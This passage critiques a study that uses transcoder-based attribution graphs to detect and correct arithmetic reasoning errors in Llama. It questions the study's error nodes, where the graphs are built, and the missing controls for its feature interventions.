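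If the graphs include these error terms, they describe the original model's activations on its own text, divided into features and an unexplained remainder. If they don't, they describe how a different model, with 32 approximate MLPs, processes text it didn't generate. That model might not make the same mistakes. Zhao and colleagues report the original model's accuracy, from 94.8% on arithmetic expressions with three operators to 52.8% on those with ten. They don't report the replacement model's accuracy or how often its predictions match the original's. They acknowledge that their analysis depends on the quality of the transcoders.

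Error nodes could also provide another explanation for the detection scores. Transcoders tend to reconstruct unusual activations badly, and wrong steps may be unusual, so the classifier might partly detect transcoder failures rather than reasoning failures. Removing the group of statistics that includes error influence lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5% to 88.3%, so this can't be the whole explanation. But poor reconstruction could also affect the other statistics, such as the number of active features.

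The graph's position also affects what it explains. By default, the researchers built it at the last token of a finished step. There it explains the prediction of whatever comes next, so it doesn't trace the choice of the wrong number. When they built it at the end of the previous step, before the mistake, the arithmetic score was still 86.0%, so some sign of the coming error was already present.

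Their causal evidence consists of two corrected solutions. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model first calculated 5 + 9 = 14, then wrongly multiplied 7 by 14. The graph contained a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero and let the model continue, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147. In the other case, strengthening a multiplication feature changed the answer from −42 to the correct −41.

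The first result shows less about reasoning than it seems. The last layer's MLP affects only the choice of the next token, because no later layer reads its output and the cache doesn't store it. Suppressing a multiplication feature there probably made "Multiply" less likely, and "Add" took its place. The rest of the solution then followed from the new text. This shows that the solution's success depended on one word, but not why the model gave the wrong word a higher probability.

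It is also unclear whether the original model or the one with transcoders wrote the corrected solution. If the transcoders were in place, they might have changed the word even without the intervention. To rule this out, the researchers could run the same model with no feature changed, and then with an unrelated feature of similar strength set to zero. They could also subtract the multiplication feature's contribution from the output of the original MLP. If the original model then writes "Add" and the controls still write "Multiply", the finding applies to Llama itself.
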